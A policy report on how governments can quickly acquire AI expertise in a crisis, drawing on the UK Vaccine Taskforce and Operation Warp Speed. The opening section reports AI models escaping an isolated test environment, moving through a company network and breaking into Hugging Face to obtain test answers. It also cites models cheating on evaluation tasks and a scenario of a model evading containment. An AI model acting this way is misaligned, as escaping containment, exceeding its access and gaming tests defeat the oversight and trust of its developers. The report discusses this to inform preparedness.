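# How governments could quickly acquire technical competence during an AI crisis

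## What technical competence is, and why governments run short of it in a crisis

A public body has technical competence when it can understand a technical problem, judge what outsiders claim about it, buy what it needs and act on the result. Governments normally build this competence over years, through recruitment, training and long relationships with suppliers. An emergency may leave them only days or weeks, as Covid-19 did with vaccines, tests and protective equipment, and as artificial intelligence has begun to do. Officials may have to decide within days about a privately run AI system that they did not build and cannot inspect.

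An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an isolated environment without internet access. According to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the models found previously unknown software flaws and moved through OpenAI's internal network until they reached a computer with an internet connection. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July. OpenAI seems not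 to have known for about a week that its models had got out.

An official who wanted to know that week whether the models were still active, or whether another company's models could do the same, would have needed records from two private firms. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that US federal law did not require companies to report on internal models or on incidents involving them.

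### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm through misuse, theft, malfunction or unauthorised action. The Hugging Face break-in was unauthorised action by an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human supervision. Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) worked through three scenarios for the US government. One begins similarly, when a model that a company uses internally learns to get around its containment. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call.

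Another of their scenarios is the theft of model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it. A government that learns of such a theft has to work out what the stolen model can do and who has it, and it cannot solve the problem by ordering the company to switch the model off. Their remaining scenario is misuse, in which users of a public model get past its safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. In that case the government urgently needs people who know biology as well as AI, and the company can still withdraw the model or block the users.

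Most AI incidents will not be crises. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in a crisis*, a guide for British civil servants, uses that word only for emergencies that overwhelm existing systems. The break-in at Hugging Face fell well short of that. The company lost control of some internal datasets and credentials, then revoked the credentials and patched the flaws. But officials have to start judging an incident on the first day, when nobody can be sure that it isn't a crisis.

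### Four abilities

Understanding, judging, buying and acting come apart in practice, and a government can be good at one while failing at the next.

Understanding an AI incident means knowing enough about how AI systems work, and how they fail, to identify which possibilities remain open. For instance, someone has to realise that stopping the original model does not cancel the passwords it has stolen.

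Judging claims is harder, because nearly all the information comes from parties with something to lose. A company that says its model is safe will usually point to test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. It also notes that models now more often tell a test from real deployment. CNAS cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that at least one in six apparent successes by leading models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. An official who cannot ask how a model achieved its score learns little from the score. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, observes that AI briefings to policymakers are rare because there are too few expert staff, and that they tend to be sanitised. It adds that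 nobody has the resources to determine, for example, whether the AI systems already running on the government's classified networks contain exploitable flaws.

Buying means writing the specification, agreeing the contract and checking what arrives. Acting means turning a judgement into an order that people can carry out. Early in the Covid pandemic, the British health secretary set a target of 100,000 tests a day, and laboratory capacity grew fast. But the Institute for Government found that officials had paid little attention to collecting samples and returning results. Testing worked less well than it should have, even though the science was available.

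### Hire, buy or borrow

A government that lacks these abilities can hire people who have them, buy the work from a supplier, or borrow experts from an organisation that still employs them.

Britain's Incubator for AI, an example of hiring, is a team of about 60 people inside government who build AI tools for public services. One tool could cut the time most planning applications take from eight weeks to four. Wani (2026), in *How to build an AI team in government*, attributes the team's success partly to good pay, a clear purpose and less red tape. Hired staff answer only to the government and keep what they learn inside it, but finding them takes time.

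An agency buys technical competence when it pays a contractor for a safety analysis that its own staff could not perform. This can be quick, as long as somebody in the agency can tell a good analysis from a bad one.

The UK Treasury relied heavily on secondments in its response to the 2008 financial crisis. A secondment is a temporary posting in which an expert works for government while remaining employed elsewhere. The Treasury quickly assembled a team that included experts seconded from banks, law firms and the Financial Services Authority, then the industry's regulator. According to the Institute for Government, officials could find the right people because the relationships already existed. The drawback is that seconded bankers have a conflict of interest, because they advise the state on rescuing banks and then return to work for one.

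Governments can borrow information too. Before the pandemic, Britain's transport department collected figures on bus travel outside London once a quarter. A partnership with Ticketer, a company that supplies ticket machines, gave the department hourly estimates. The two sides set up the partnership far faster than they would have in normal times.

### Why the experts and the evidence are somewhere else

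Most of the people who understand the most capable AI systems work for the companies that make them. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, and they no longer disclose even the size of several of the largest models or of their training data. Any competent laboratory with a sample can study a pandemic virus, but a closed AI model sits on its owner's computers, and even the best outside experts see only what the owner allows.

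The gap is widest for models that companies use internally, whether or not they later release them. In early 2026, according to CNAS, these were about two months ahead of any public model, and no part of the US government had oversight of what they could do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that secrecy about these models keeps policymakers from assessing the risk at all. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that companies feel pressure to disclose incidents that harm others, but incidents confined to the company can remain hidden.

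Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, so government scientists can examine them in detail for as long as they like. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall these models once they are published.

### Pay

Salary rules make it hard for governments to hire AI experts from industry. The US federal government's general pay scale stops at $195,200, and its top executive scale, which covers few posts, at $250,600, according to Mahmood's (2026) *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute. The brief puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the federal cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory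 to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

The effect is visible at the US government's own testing centre for advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, while its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, runs on about $88 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more elsewhere (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). At the end of September, *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruitment page run by the centre's parent agency, NIST, listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring.

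Many capable people will take a pay cut to work in government for a while, though. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme announced in December 2025 that offers technologists government posts of one to two years, drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That total does not show whether they included the few people who know frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

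The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) proposes that the United States prepare for a crisis with surge capacity, meaning outside experts or suppliers whom a government can put to work quickly for a short period. It argues that keeping enough specialists on staff for the worst crisis would cost too much, because the government would have to pay hundreds of experts competitive salaries.

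### Rules that are slow on purpose

Ordinary federal hiring takes months, and much of the delay is deliberate. The rules on ranking and interviewing candidates date from efforts to stop officials from giving jobs to friends, but Mahmood thinks they now only slow hiring down. Rules also slow purchasing. The Pentagon must classify its spending as research, procurement or maintenance, and Mahmood reports that software purchases routinely stall for months because a software product involves all three.

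Some of the procedures that slow governments down prevent losses. In 2020 the British government wanted to get loans to small businesses quickly, and its Bounce Back Loan scheme was running within two weeks of the first proposal. Officials wrote the fraud assessment only after lending had begun. The government estimates that this lapse cost between £3.3 billion and £7.7 billion, according to the Institute for Government. Britain also wasted money on protective equipment that year. A government in a hurry therefore has to choose which checks it can postpone, and that choice itself takes some competence.

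### The informed buyer

Governments cannot solve the problem with money alone, because a buyer has to know something to spend it well. An informed buyer knows enough to specify what it needs and check what it is sold. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, calls this being an intelligent customer. Its *Intelligent customer capability* (2026) defines this as having "a clear understanding and knowledge of the product or service being supplied". In its example, a firm that contracts out a safety analysis must be able to confirm that the contractor is qualified and the method suitable, ask sensible questions, and understand the limits of the answer, but it does not need to be able to do the analysis itself.

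Even that modest standard is out of reach for an organisation that starts with no expertise. Suppose a ministry with no AI staff advertises for an expert after an incident. Fifty confident people apply, and the interview panel cannot tell which of them are wrong. It could hire an adviser to choose the expert, but it would have the same problem choosing the adviser. Degrees and job titles give outsiders some guidance, though they lag behind a field that changes every few months. Personal recommendation worked in 2008, but it favoured people whom officials already knew. Checkable results are the best signal where they exist. If a consultant claims to have fixed a fault, for example, anyone can see whether the machine runs. A claim that a model is now under control cannot be checked so easily, for the same reasons that test scores are hard to trust.

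Governments can also employ experts and fail to consult them. The British government spends at least £14 billion a year on digital technology and has about 28,000 digital and data staff, but the National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) found that commercial teams often buy without involving them. Some chief digital officers told the auditors that they learned of a purchase only after someone had signed the contract. Fifteen people manage the relationship with the 19 largest digital suppliers. The auditors found that five large programmes had delays totalling at least 29 years and more than £3 billion in extra costs, partly because of the commercial approach. A government buying technology in a crisis would not have the years of preparation that these purchases had.

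### Five questions for comparing cases

Pandemic vaccines, virus tests and AI testing bodies are too different to compare well by how quickly governments acquired them. Five questions show what matters in each case.

1. How long did the government take to reach its first competent decision? Every mechanism has a lead time, the time between deciding to use it and getting useful work from it. An announcement or a signed contract does not end the lead time. Bounce Back Loans launched in two weeks, but officials had not yet assessed the main risk.

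2. What existed beforehand? The 2008 team looks like improvisation until one asks how the Treasury knew whom to telephone. Existing staff, contracts, laboratories and friendships all count here, and so does institutional memory, which the Institute for Government considers weak in British departments because experience stays in the heads of individuals who then move on.

3. Who had access to the evidence? In an AI incident this means logs, model weights and the engineers who ran the system. CAISSI tests companies' models before release only because NIST's partners agree to it.

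4. Who had the authority to act? Expert advice is of little use if nobody can give the order, or if several departments each suppose that another will. Severe floods hit England in June 2007 and again in July. Ministers activated COBR, the central crisis committee, only for the July floods, and an independent review found that response better co-ordinated and more focused than the one a month earlier.

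5. How did the government check conflicts of interest and spending? During the pandemic British ministers issued several formal directions, written orders to go ahead with spending, partly because officials had no time to confirm value for money. A direction at least leaves a record of who took the risk. Borrowed experts and emergency contracts need some equivalent, such as a public register of interests or an audit that starts while the work is still going on.

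## The UK Vaccine Taskforce: outside experts inside a government department

In the spring of 2020 the British government wanted to buy vaccines against Covid-19, though nobody had ever produced a successful vaccine against any human coronavirus. Its officials knew little about the companies that might make one, so the government set up the Vaccine Taskforce, a temporary unit with a single goal, its own leaders from the drug industry, and faster approvals than the rest of the department. The taskforce had outline deals for several vaccines by the end of July, and the public vaccination programme began on 8 December.

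The fullest account of the taskforce is the *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2024), which its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. She is defending her own record and harshly criticizes civil servants who cannot answer back, so her dates and sums deserve more trust than her judgments of people.

### From an advisory board to a taskforce

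Bingham believes Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, set up the taskforce in March 2020. He wanted a dedicated team, separate from the health department, to handle the development, manufacture and purchase of vaccines. It began as a small group of civil servants in the business department under Alexandra Jones, its director of science, research and innovation. They had little expertise in pharmaceuticals and no close relationships with vaccine companies. Vallance therefore gathered an advisory board of academics and industry people, who met the officials by video call every two weeks. Jones invited Bingham to join the board on 1 April.

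The expert group's fortnightly advice achieved little. One early member, whose statement the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) has published, thought after an initial meeting that the group risked becoming "a talking shop". Alok Sharma, the business secretary, publicly launched the taskforce on 17 April, led by Vallance and Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer. When Bingham took over a month later, she found that officials had given a management consultancy the job of surveying the world's vaccines and recommending which to buy. The consultancy had no specialist knowledge of vaccines, and the officials did not know enough about the subject to recognise this.

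On 5 May Matt Hancock, the health secretary, asked Bingham on behalf of the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, to chair a revised taskforce led by industry experts. She accepted the next day, on conditions:

- a clear mandate and a direct reporting line to the Prime Minister
- a place inside the business department, with rapid decisions
- a dedicated budget across government, with timelines
- a term of six months
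- the right to approve all communications in advance

Her appointment letter of 15 May largely reflected these terms. She started on 16 May, unpaid. Vallance conceived the taskforce and led it at first, and Bingham was chair from then on, though some press reports have since described Vallance as leading it throughout.

Almost everything on that list concerns authority. The government had already had access to Bingham's knowledge and contacts for five weeks through her seat on the advisory board. In May she gained the power to set a strategy, recruit people and take a proposal to ministers. Early on, she moved the vaccine survey from the consultants to specialists.

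### Recruitment through trusted networks

A ministry with no experts cannot easily tell which applicants are competent. Britain partly avoided this problem because Vallance had run research and development at the drug company GSK before he joined the government. He had known Bingham since 2006 and had watched her build biotech companies. Jones put Bingham on the list for the advisory board, but Vallance was the one who could judge her suitability.

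After that, each recruit could vouch for the next. Clive Dix, a biotech executive, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he approached Bingham on 6 May, the day she accepted the job. She had known him for more than 15 years and had backed him to run two companies. As her deputy, he assembled the team that carried out due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a product and its maker before committing money. One member had run clinical development for the vaccine businesses of Novartis and GSK. Ian McCubbin, who led the British biotech industry's group on manufacturing, took charge of production. Divya Chadha Manek came from the National Institute for Health Research, the public body that funds and supports clinical trials, where she had dealt with the companies that ran them.

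The industry experts did not necessarily know how to get a contract through Whitehall. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, chose Nick Elliott as the taskforce's director general. Elliott had a military background and had most recently worked in defence procurement. Bingham appointed the industry experts, while Elliott built the official side. The two sides met in a steering group of 11 people, each with a defined task and the freedom to recruit for it. Maddy McTernan, from the body that manages the government's stakes in companies, negotiated the contracts. Ruth Todd, who ran the programme, had worked with Elliott at the Ministry of Defence, so the official side also recruited people it already knew. Bingham estimates that the taskforce had a strategy and a team within six weeks of her appointment. More than 150 people worked in it by the time she left in December.

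A call in July shows why the pairing mattered. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech had just agreed outline terms with the taskforce when they warned that the US government planned to requisition all the available vaccine. Britain could secure its place only by agreeing, within 24 hours, to cover the companies' legal liability if the vaccine harmed people. Elliott and McTernan got the wording through Whitehall in time because officials had spent the previous weeks estimating the possible cost and Bingham had already explained the issue to ministers. A scientist who identified Pfizer as a good bet might not have known how to arrange a state indemnity that quickly.

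Personal connections helped the taskforce reach vaccine makers as well as recruit staff. In May, Bingham reached BioNTech through an executive she had once backed at another company, and Britain became the first country to sign outline terms for BioNTech's vaccine.

Bingham's own evidence shows a weakness in the same method. The taskforce had more ties to GSK and its French partner Sanofi than to most suppliers. Dix had headed research at one of GSK's predecessor companies, and former Sanofi employees sat on his team. They regarded the two firms' joint vaccine as the reliable choice if newer technologies failed. It was the slowest of the taskforce's choices, apparently because of mistakes in its design and dosing, and Bingham concedes that they were wrong. Even so, the evidence does not suggest that the team simply favoured its friends. When she arrived, people in government expected to back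 a vaccine from Imperial College London, but the specialists rejected it because they doubted that anyone could make it at scale.

### Seven vaccines, and the odds on each

At her first advisory meeting, on 3 April, Bingham asked the vaccine experts how likely any one vaccine was to succeed. They put the chance at 15% for a vaccine already in clinical trials and 10% or less for one not yet in trials. She and Dix responded as venture capitalists do, by spreading the money over several vaccines.

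If each of seven vaccines has a 15% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is 0.85⁷, or about 32%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 68%. In May, some people expected Britain to back three vaccines, from Oxford University, Imperial and the American company Moderna. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of three works is about 39%.

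Vaccines that work in the same way can fail for the same reason, so the real chance of success depends on how different they are. The taskforce bought four types. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus, and a viral vector vaccine delivers such instructions inside a harmless virus. Protein vaccines contain the piece itself, and whole-virus vaccines contain the entire virus, inactivated. The mRNA vaccines were quick to design, but no regulator had ever approved one. Protein and whole-virus vaccines were slower but much better understood. Six of the seven vaccines targeted the spike protein on the virus's surface. The taskforce bought Valneva's whole-virus vaccine partly in case that protein changed.

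Dix's team narrowed about 190 candidates to 30, then 23, then 15. Each vaccine had to be likely to enter clinical trials in 2020, and its maker needed a credible plan for producing it in huge quantities. The team considered the evidence on safety first, then whether the vaccine would work and win approval, then whether anyone could manufacture it quickly. Price was not the deciding factor. The team had expected to need up to 12 vaccines but concluded that seven were varied enough.

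| Developer | Type | Doses agreed in 2020 | UK approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 million | December 2020 |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | January 2021 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 million | May 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | 60 million | February 2022 |
| Valneva | Whole virus | 60 million | April 2022 |
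| GSK/Sanofi | Protein | 60 million | December 2022 |

All seven vaccines were eventually approved. If each had an independent 15% chance, the odds of that were about one in 600,000, so the estimate was much too low for these vaccines. This was partly because the team had picked the strongest candidates from a long list. The spike protein also proved to be a good target, which helped nearly all of them at once. Nobody knew this in May 2020, and only two of the seven arrived in time for the first winter.

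Most of these deals were advance purchase agreements, contracts with a named supplier to buy a product still in development, usually with money paid up front. They typically began as non-binding outline terms and became contracts months later. AstraZeneca agreed outline terms in April and a contract in late August. Pfizer and BioNTech signed outline terms in July and a contract in October, and Moderna's contract followed in November. The medicines regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and vaccination began six days later, less than seven months after Bingham started.

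Britain wanted doses for about 30 million people at the time, which made it a small customer beside the United States or the European Union. The taskforce tried to make up for this by being useful to its suppliers. It booked two years of capacity at a Welsh vial-filling plant, knowing that such plants were scarce worldwide. It also created an online register of volunteers for vaccine trials. The website failed on its first day in July, but 500,000 people had signed up by the middle of 2021, and nearly 50,000 volunteers took part in trials. The taskforce had to understand how companies develop vaccines to know that these things were worth offering.

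### What was there already

Work on the Oxford vaccine began in January 2020, and the government agreed in March to pay £2.2 million for its trials. John Bell, an Oxford professor who advised the government on life sciences, brought the university together with AstraZeneca in April. The basic deal for Britain's largest order was in place before Bingham became chair. Without her team, the country would probably still have had that vaccine, but it might not have had early access to Pfizer's, which arrived first.

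Work on manufacturing had also started early. In February nearly 40 companies, charities and universities formed a volunteer consortium to help Oxford scale up production, through an industry group set up after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The state's own preparation had gone less well. It had committed £66 million to a national vaccine manufacturing centre, but builders were due to start only in April 2020. McCubbin proposed spending the centre's equipment money at an existing company, Oxford Biomedica, and moving the centre's specialist staff there as well. The taskforce did this with a further £38 million. The outsider's proposal produced a working factory because the money, the staff and a suitable company all existed.

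### Who approved the spending

The outsiders never had authority to commit public money. Dix's team recommended a vaccine, the steering group agreed to pursue it and McTernan negotiated the terms. Elliott then prepared a business case, often more than 100 pages long, and took it to the business department's permanent secretary, the official who answers personally for the department's spending. A panel of four ministers from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office made the final decision. The ministers met at short notice, and Bingham thinks the arrangement worked well. Her main objection is that the standard business case template had sections on strategy and economics but none on science.

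The Treasury was slower with the overall budget. In early June the taskforce estimated it would need about £5 billion, a figure Bingham calls largely guesswork. The Treasury approved up to £5.2 billion in September. The delay did little harm, since the team could negotiate in the meantime and needed formal consent only for binding contracts.

By Bingham's figures, the seven agreements covered up to 357 million doses at a potential cost of £3.7 billion, or about £10 a dose. Five were binding contracts by 8 December 2020. These included £914 million in upfront payments, which the taskforce agreed before any vaccine was approved. Such at-risk funding pays for development or production before anyone knows whether the product works. AstraZeneca made no profit on its vaccine, but the government could not have recovered its upfront money if the vaccine had failed. The taskforce had also committed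 £302 million to manufacturing projects.

The taskforce did turn down some risks. Moderna offered Britain early access if it paid for its whole order immediately. The company answered questions about its factories reluctantly, and Dix came to believe that Britain would see few doses before the middle of 2021. So the taskforce declined to commit several hundred million dollars and ordered only 7 million doses. The vaccine proved effective, but a larger order would have arrived too late to be much use.

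### The criticisms

The government did not advertise Bingham's post, and she confirms that there was no formal open selection. As she understands it, officials reviewed a broad list of names and the Prime Minister largely made the decision. She had been at university with Johnson, and her mother's cousin is married to his sister. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister while the Treasury was considering the taskforce's budget. Bingham replies that the job was temporary, unpaid and advisory, that she was not close to Johnson, and that ministers took the spending decisions. This is a fair answer to the charge that she could enrich her friends, but it does not explain how the government would have found an equally good candidate whom nobody in power knew.

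A health department official examined Bingham's investments and company roles, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. Bingham left two outside boards. Her firm, SV Health Investors, agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid vaccine companies while she was chair, and a listed trust it managed stopped trading vaccine shares for all of 2020 and for 12 months after she left. This could have cost the trust money, because vaccine shares made up a large part of the index it followed. As far as she knows, everyone in the taskforce went through the same review.

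These checks dealt with shareholdings. Relationships are harder to screen, and she had them with several companies that were selling to the government. Pfizer, GSK and Johnson & Johnson (the parent of Janssen) had all invested in a dementia fund that her firm manages, and AstraZeneca had bought one of its companies. The government appointed her partly because she knew these people, so it could not remove the ordinary goodwill between business partners without losing a reason for hiring her. It could stop her from profiting on vaccine shares, and its remaining protection was to have somebody else sign the contracts.

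Critics also attacked the taskforce's spending on outside communications advisers. Bingham says the business department's press office could not support a campaign to recruit trial volunteers. A former head of the national clinical research network recommended a firm called Admiral Associates, which was already working for the National Institute for Health Research. Bingham says she had no previous connection with the firm and no control over the budget, and that civil servants arranged the contract.

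In July 2020, before the taskforce had signed any contracts, the National Audit Office decided to examine its work. Bingham objected, and the auditors postponed the start by a month. She later told the head of the office that the audit had distracted her team at a crucial time, that the auditors lacked specialist skills, and that starting in November or later would have produced better insight. But the government had signed five contracts by 8 December, and an audit that began then could have had little effect on them. Auditors of emergency purchases also need some technical competence, and governments seldom plan for that.

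In the summer she asked Richard Sykes, a former chairman of GSK, to review the taskforce after people elsewhere in government had questioned its competence. His praise carries limited weight because she chose him. In November a team from the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which reports to the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, also judged the taskforce favourably.

### How it ended

Bingham's six-month term, extended by a month, ended in December 2020 as vaccination was beginning. Dix succeeded her but, according to Bingham, never received a letter of engagement or the same authority, and he left in April 2021. Over time, she says, civil servants removed the industry experts, and the taskforce moved to the health department.

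The government later cancelled its contract with Valneva, three weeks before the company's final trial results, which were good. Bingham calls the cancellation improper and says it damaged trust across the industry. Britain already had enough vaccine and so had reason to stop paying for more, but alleging that Valneva had breached its contract was a poor way to keep the company willing to help next time.

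In December 2020 the taskforce proposed a permanent National Vaccines Agency with an independent board and a chairman from industry, according to the text released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Bingham heard that the business department would not publish the recommendations because readers might take them for government policy. They stayed out of public view until Dix gave them to a parliamentary committee, Wise (2024) reported in the medical journal *The BMJ*. The UK Health Security Agency (2025) says it now brings together expertise from the taskforce and several other bodies. An agency can take over files and some staff in this way, but it is less likely to have a deputy chair who can ring the head of a vaccine company, because the people with those contacts left.

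### The Antivirals Taskforce

In 2021 the government tried the same model for drugs. Its Antivirals Taskforce was meant to find treatments that people could take soon after infection, and it too had an outside chair from the drug industry, Eddie Gray. Gray complained that funding came slowly and that the government later cut it. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the lawyer for Clinically Vulnerable Families, which represents people at high risk from Covid, argued that the vaccine programme had the highest priority, independence and funding, while work on treatments was slower, more bureaucratic and achieved less.

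Money and access to ministers may explain why the Vaccine Taskforce did better than Gray's group, but the two differed in too many other ways to tell which difference mattered most. Bingham points out that Gray's group had a less clear remit and only two antivirals to consider, with little data on either, and that antivirals take longer to develop than vaccines and work less well. Britain also had vaccines in use by then, so a minister deciding what to fund would have felt less urgency. The pandemic's biggest success in treatment, the finding that the steroid dexamethasone saves lives, came from the RECOVERY trial, which did not depend on either taskforce.

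The Vaccine Taskforce also tried to buy protection for people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. AstraZeneca was developing a long-acting mixture of antibodies, later called Evusheld, that could protect them for at least six months, and Dix's team judged it the most promising product of its kind. In June 2020 the taskforce provisionally agreed to buy enough for 500,000 people. When Bingham later asked the health department for the minimum number it wanted to protect, officials told her they no longer wanted any, and no contract followed. The experts and the supplier were the same as for the Oxford vaccine, and the team had done the same kind of checks, but Evusheld went through the health service's slower process for treatments, which weighs cost against benefit to patients.

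Bingham calls the refusal a serious mistake that probably led to deaths. But the department had an argument about value for money, since she puts the price of such mixtures at about £1,000 a dose, against £10 for a typical vaccine. At that price, one round for 500,000 people would have cost around £500 million, and the protection might have lasted only half a year. Whoever was right, the taskforce's technical judgement allowed it to recommend the purchase but not to order it. The Antivirals Taskforce also had an outside chair and industry experts, but a government can copy both without giving the new unit any of the priority that made the Vaccine Taskforce quick.

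### When to use a taskforce

Ministers have kept using the label since, including for AI in 2023 and 2026. Bingham complains that the government has compared many initiatives to the Vaccine Taskforce when they lack what made it work. The number of such units that can work at once is also limited, because four ministers can drop other business to approve one unit's contracts at short notice, but they can't do that for ten units.

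Bingham protected her position by keeping the taskforce's job narrow. Sharma wanted it to cover treatments from the start, but she advised against this because large trials of existing drugs were already under way and the extra work might have stretched her team too thin. She also had a deadline and numerical targets. Few government problems have a goal as easy to measure as doses of an approved vaccine, or an independent regulator to test whether the experts chose well.

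More radically, she thinks governments should not need taskforces at all. She says the UK needed one in 2020 because governments had neglected their relationships with vaccine companies for years. She would appoint a permanent pandemic security expert from the private sector, with a budget and a direct line to the Prime Minister.

The inquiry published its report on vaccines and treatments (Module 4) on 16 April 2026, and it is more favourable to taskforces. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* attributes the vaccine programme's success partly to the excellent work of temporary units, notably the Vaccine Taskforce, along with decades of earlier research, strong clinical trials and the willingness to fund vaccines at risk. She wants future pandemic plans to allow specialist taskforces to be set up rapidly. She also recommends an expert advisory panel to oversee Britain's readiness to develop,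 buy and manufacture vaccines and drugs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Use pharmacies earlier in future pandemics, says COVID-19 inquiry* (2026) reports that the panel would be a standing one, and quotes the inquiry's warning that Britain will be worse prepared "if industry has deserted the UK".

A standing panel would give officials someone to call on the first day, and save weeks like those in March and April 2020 when they were still working out whom to consult. But a panel that only advises would be much like the board that Vallance assembled that March, and officials and ministers would still have to decide who could act on its advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include a register of experts willing to serve in emergencies, and central taskforces for which governments would agree in advance on the key roles and how to fill them. Those taskforces would co-ordinate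 advice and data across government, so a specialist purchasing unit would still need its own version of the conditions that Bingham set out on 6 May.

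## Operation Warp Speed: standing agencies, flexible contracts and military logistics

On 15 May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, make and distribute Covid-19 vaccines much faster than usual. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran it jointly, aiming to produce 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) reports that the total had reached at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

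President Trump named Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, as chief scientist. Gustave Perna, an army general who specialised in logistics, ran the programme with him. Their partnership resembled Bingham and Elliott's in London, but Slaoui and Perna had much less to build.

### What already existed

HHS already contained the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal agency that funds vaccines, drugs and other products for public health emergencies. Companies seeking BARDA funding must supply evidence matched to a nine-level scale, which runs from basic research on a disease to large-scale manufacture of a licensed product. BARDA therefore had staff used to judging drug companies' claims. HHS funded development or trials at Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi in March and April 2020, before Warp Speed existed and while British officials were assembling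 an advisory board.

Some contracts were even older. BARDA had signed an agreement with Janssen in August 2017 for work on other diseases, and officials added a Covid vaccine to it. The agreement eventually provided $1.1 billion for development and trials.

Government agencies had also supported the underlying science before the pandemic. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had worked for years on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best provokes antibodies. They then helped Moderna with its Covid vaccine.

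Procurement was the weak point. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) reports that, according to senior officials, the pandemic overwhelmed HHS's contracting staff, who were too few and lacked enough expertise. BARDA could use its most flexible type of contract only for research and development, while the Defense Department could also use it for production. So HHS used the Army's contracting office in New Jersey, which already had an umbrella agreement, dating from April 2016, with a consortium of companies and universities working on medical defence. The agreement was meant to protect soldiers and had a 20-year term and a $10 billion ceiling. Four of the six big vaccine orders went through it.

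### Six vaccines on three technologies

Slaoui's team required each vaccine to have strong laboratory or early trial data and to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020. Its maker had to show that it could produce more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. The programme chose six vaccines, two each from three technologies: mRNA, viral vectors and proteins. Choosing two of each type gave some protection if one company ran into problems. Britain's seven vaccines were the same six plus Valneva's.

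Companies saved time mainly by overlapping steps they normally take in order. One told GAO that it usually spends about six months reviewing mid-stage trial data before starting a large trial, but that this time the review took three weeks. All six companies still collected early safety data from a small group before moving to thousands of volunteers. They also started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, and the government covered much of the cost with at-risk funding.

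### Paying for development or paying for doses

Each production order was an advance purchase agreement like those Britain signed. It named one supplier, unlike an advance market commitment, which any maker can fulfil. But the US agreements differed greatly in when the government paid.

Moderna was a young company and needed cash. HHS gave it $430 million in April 2020 for clinical trials and preparing its factories. In August the Army ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each and paid in stages as Moderna met milestones, without waiting for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise the vaccine. The contract added $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021, which it did. The government also had the option to buy 400 million more doses at $16.50 each.

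Pfizer took no development money from the government. It agreed to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each, and the government would pay only after the FDA authorised the vaccine and the doses arrived.

The two arrangements cost about the same. With the April award and the bonus, Moderna's first 100 million doses came to at least $19.55 each, five cents more than Pfizer's. The government carried more risk with Moderna but got more access. Moderna and the other four companies that took development funding let officials into their factories to watch production. Each also agreed that if it went bankrupt or chose to stop making its vaccine, it would license the formula and know-how so that another firm could produce the vaccine for the government. Pfizer agreed to neither condition. The licensing clause did not cover quality problems or price rises, and the government would still have needed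 someone able to use the formula.

| Company | First order of 100 million doses | When the government paid | US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
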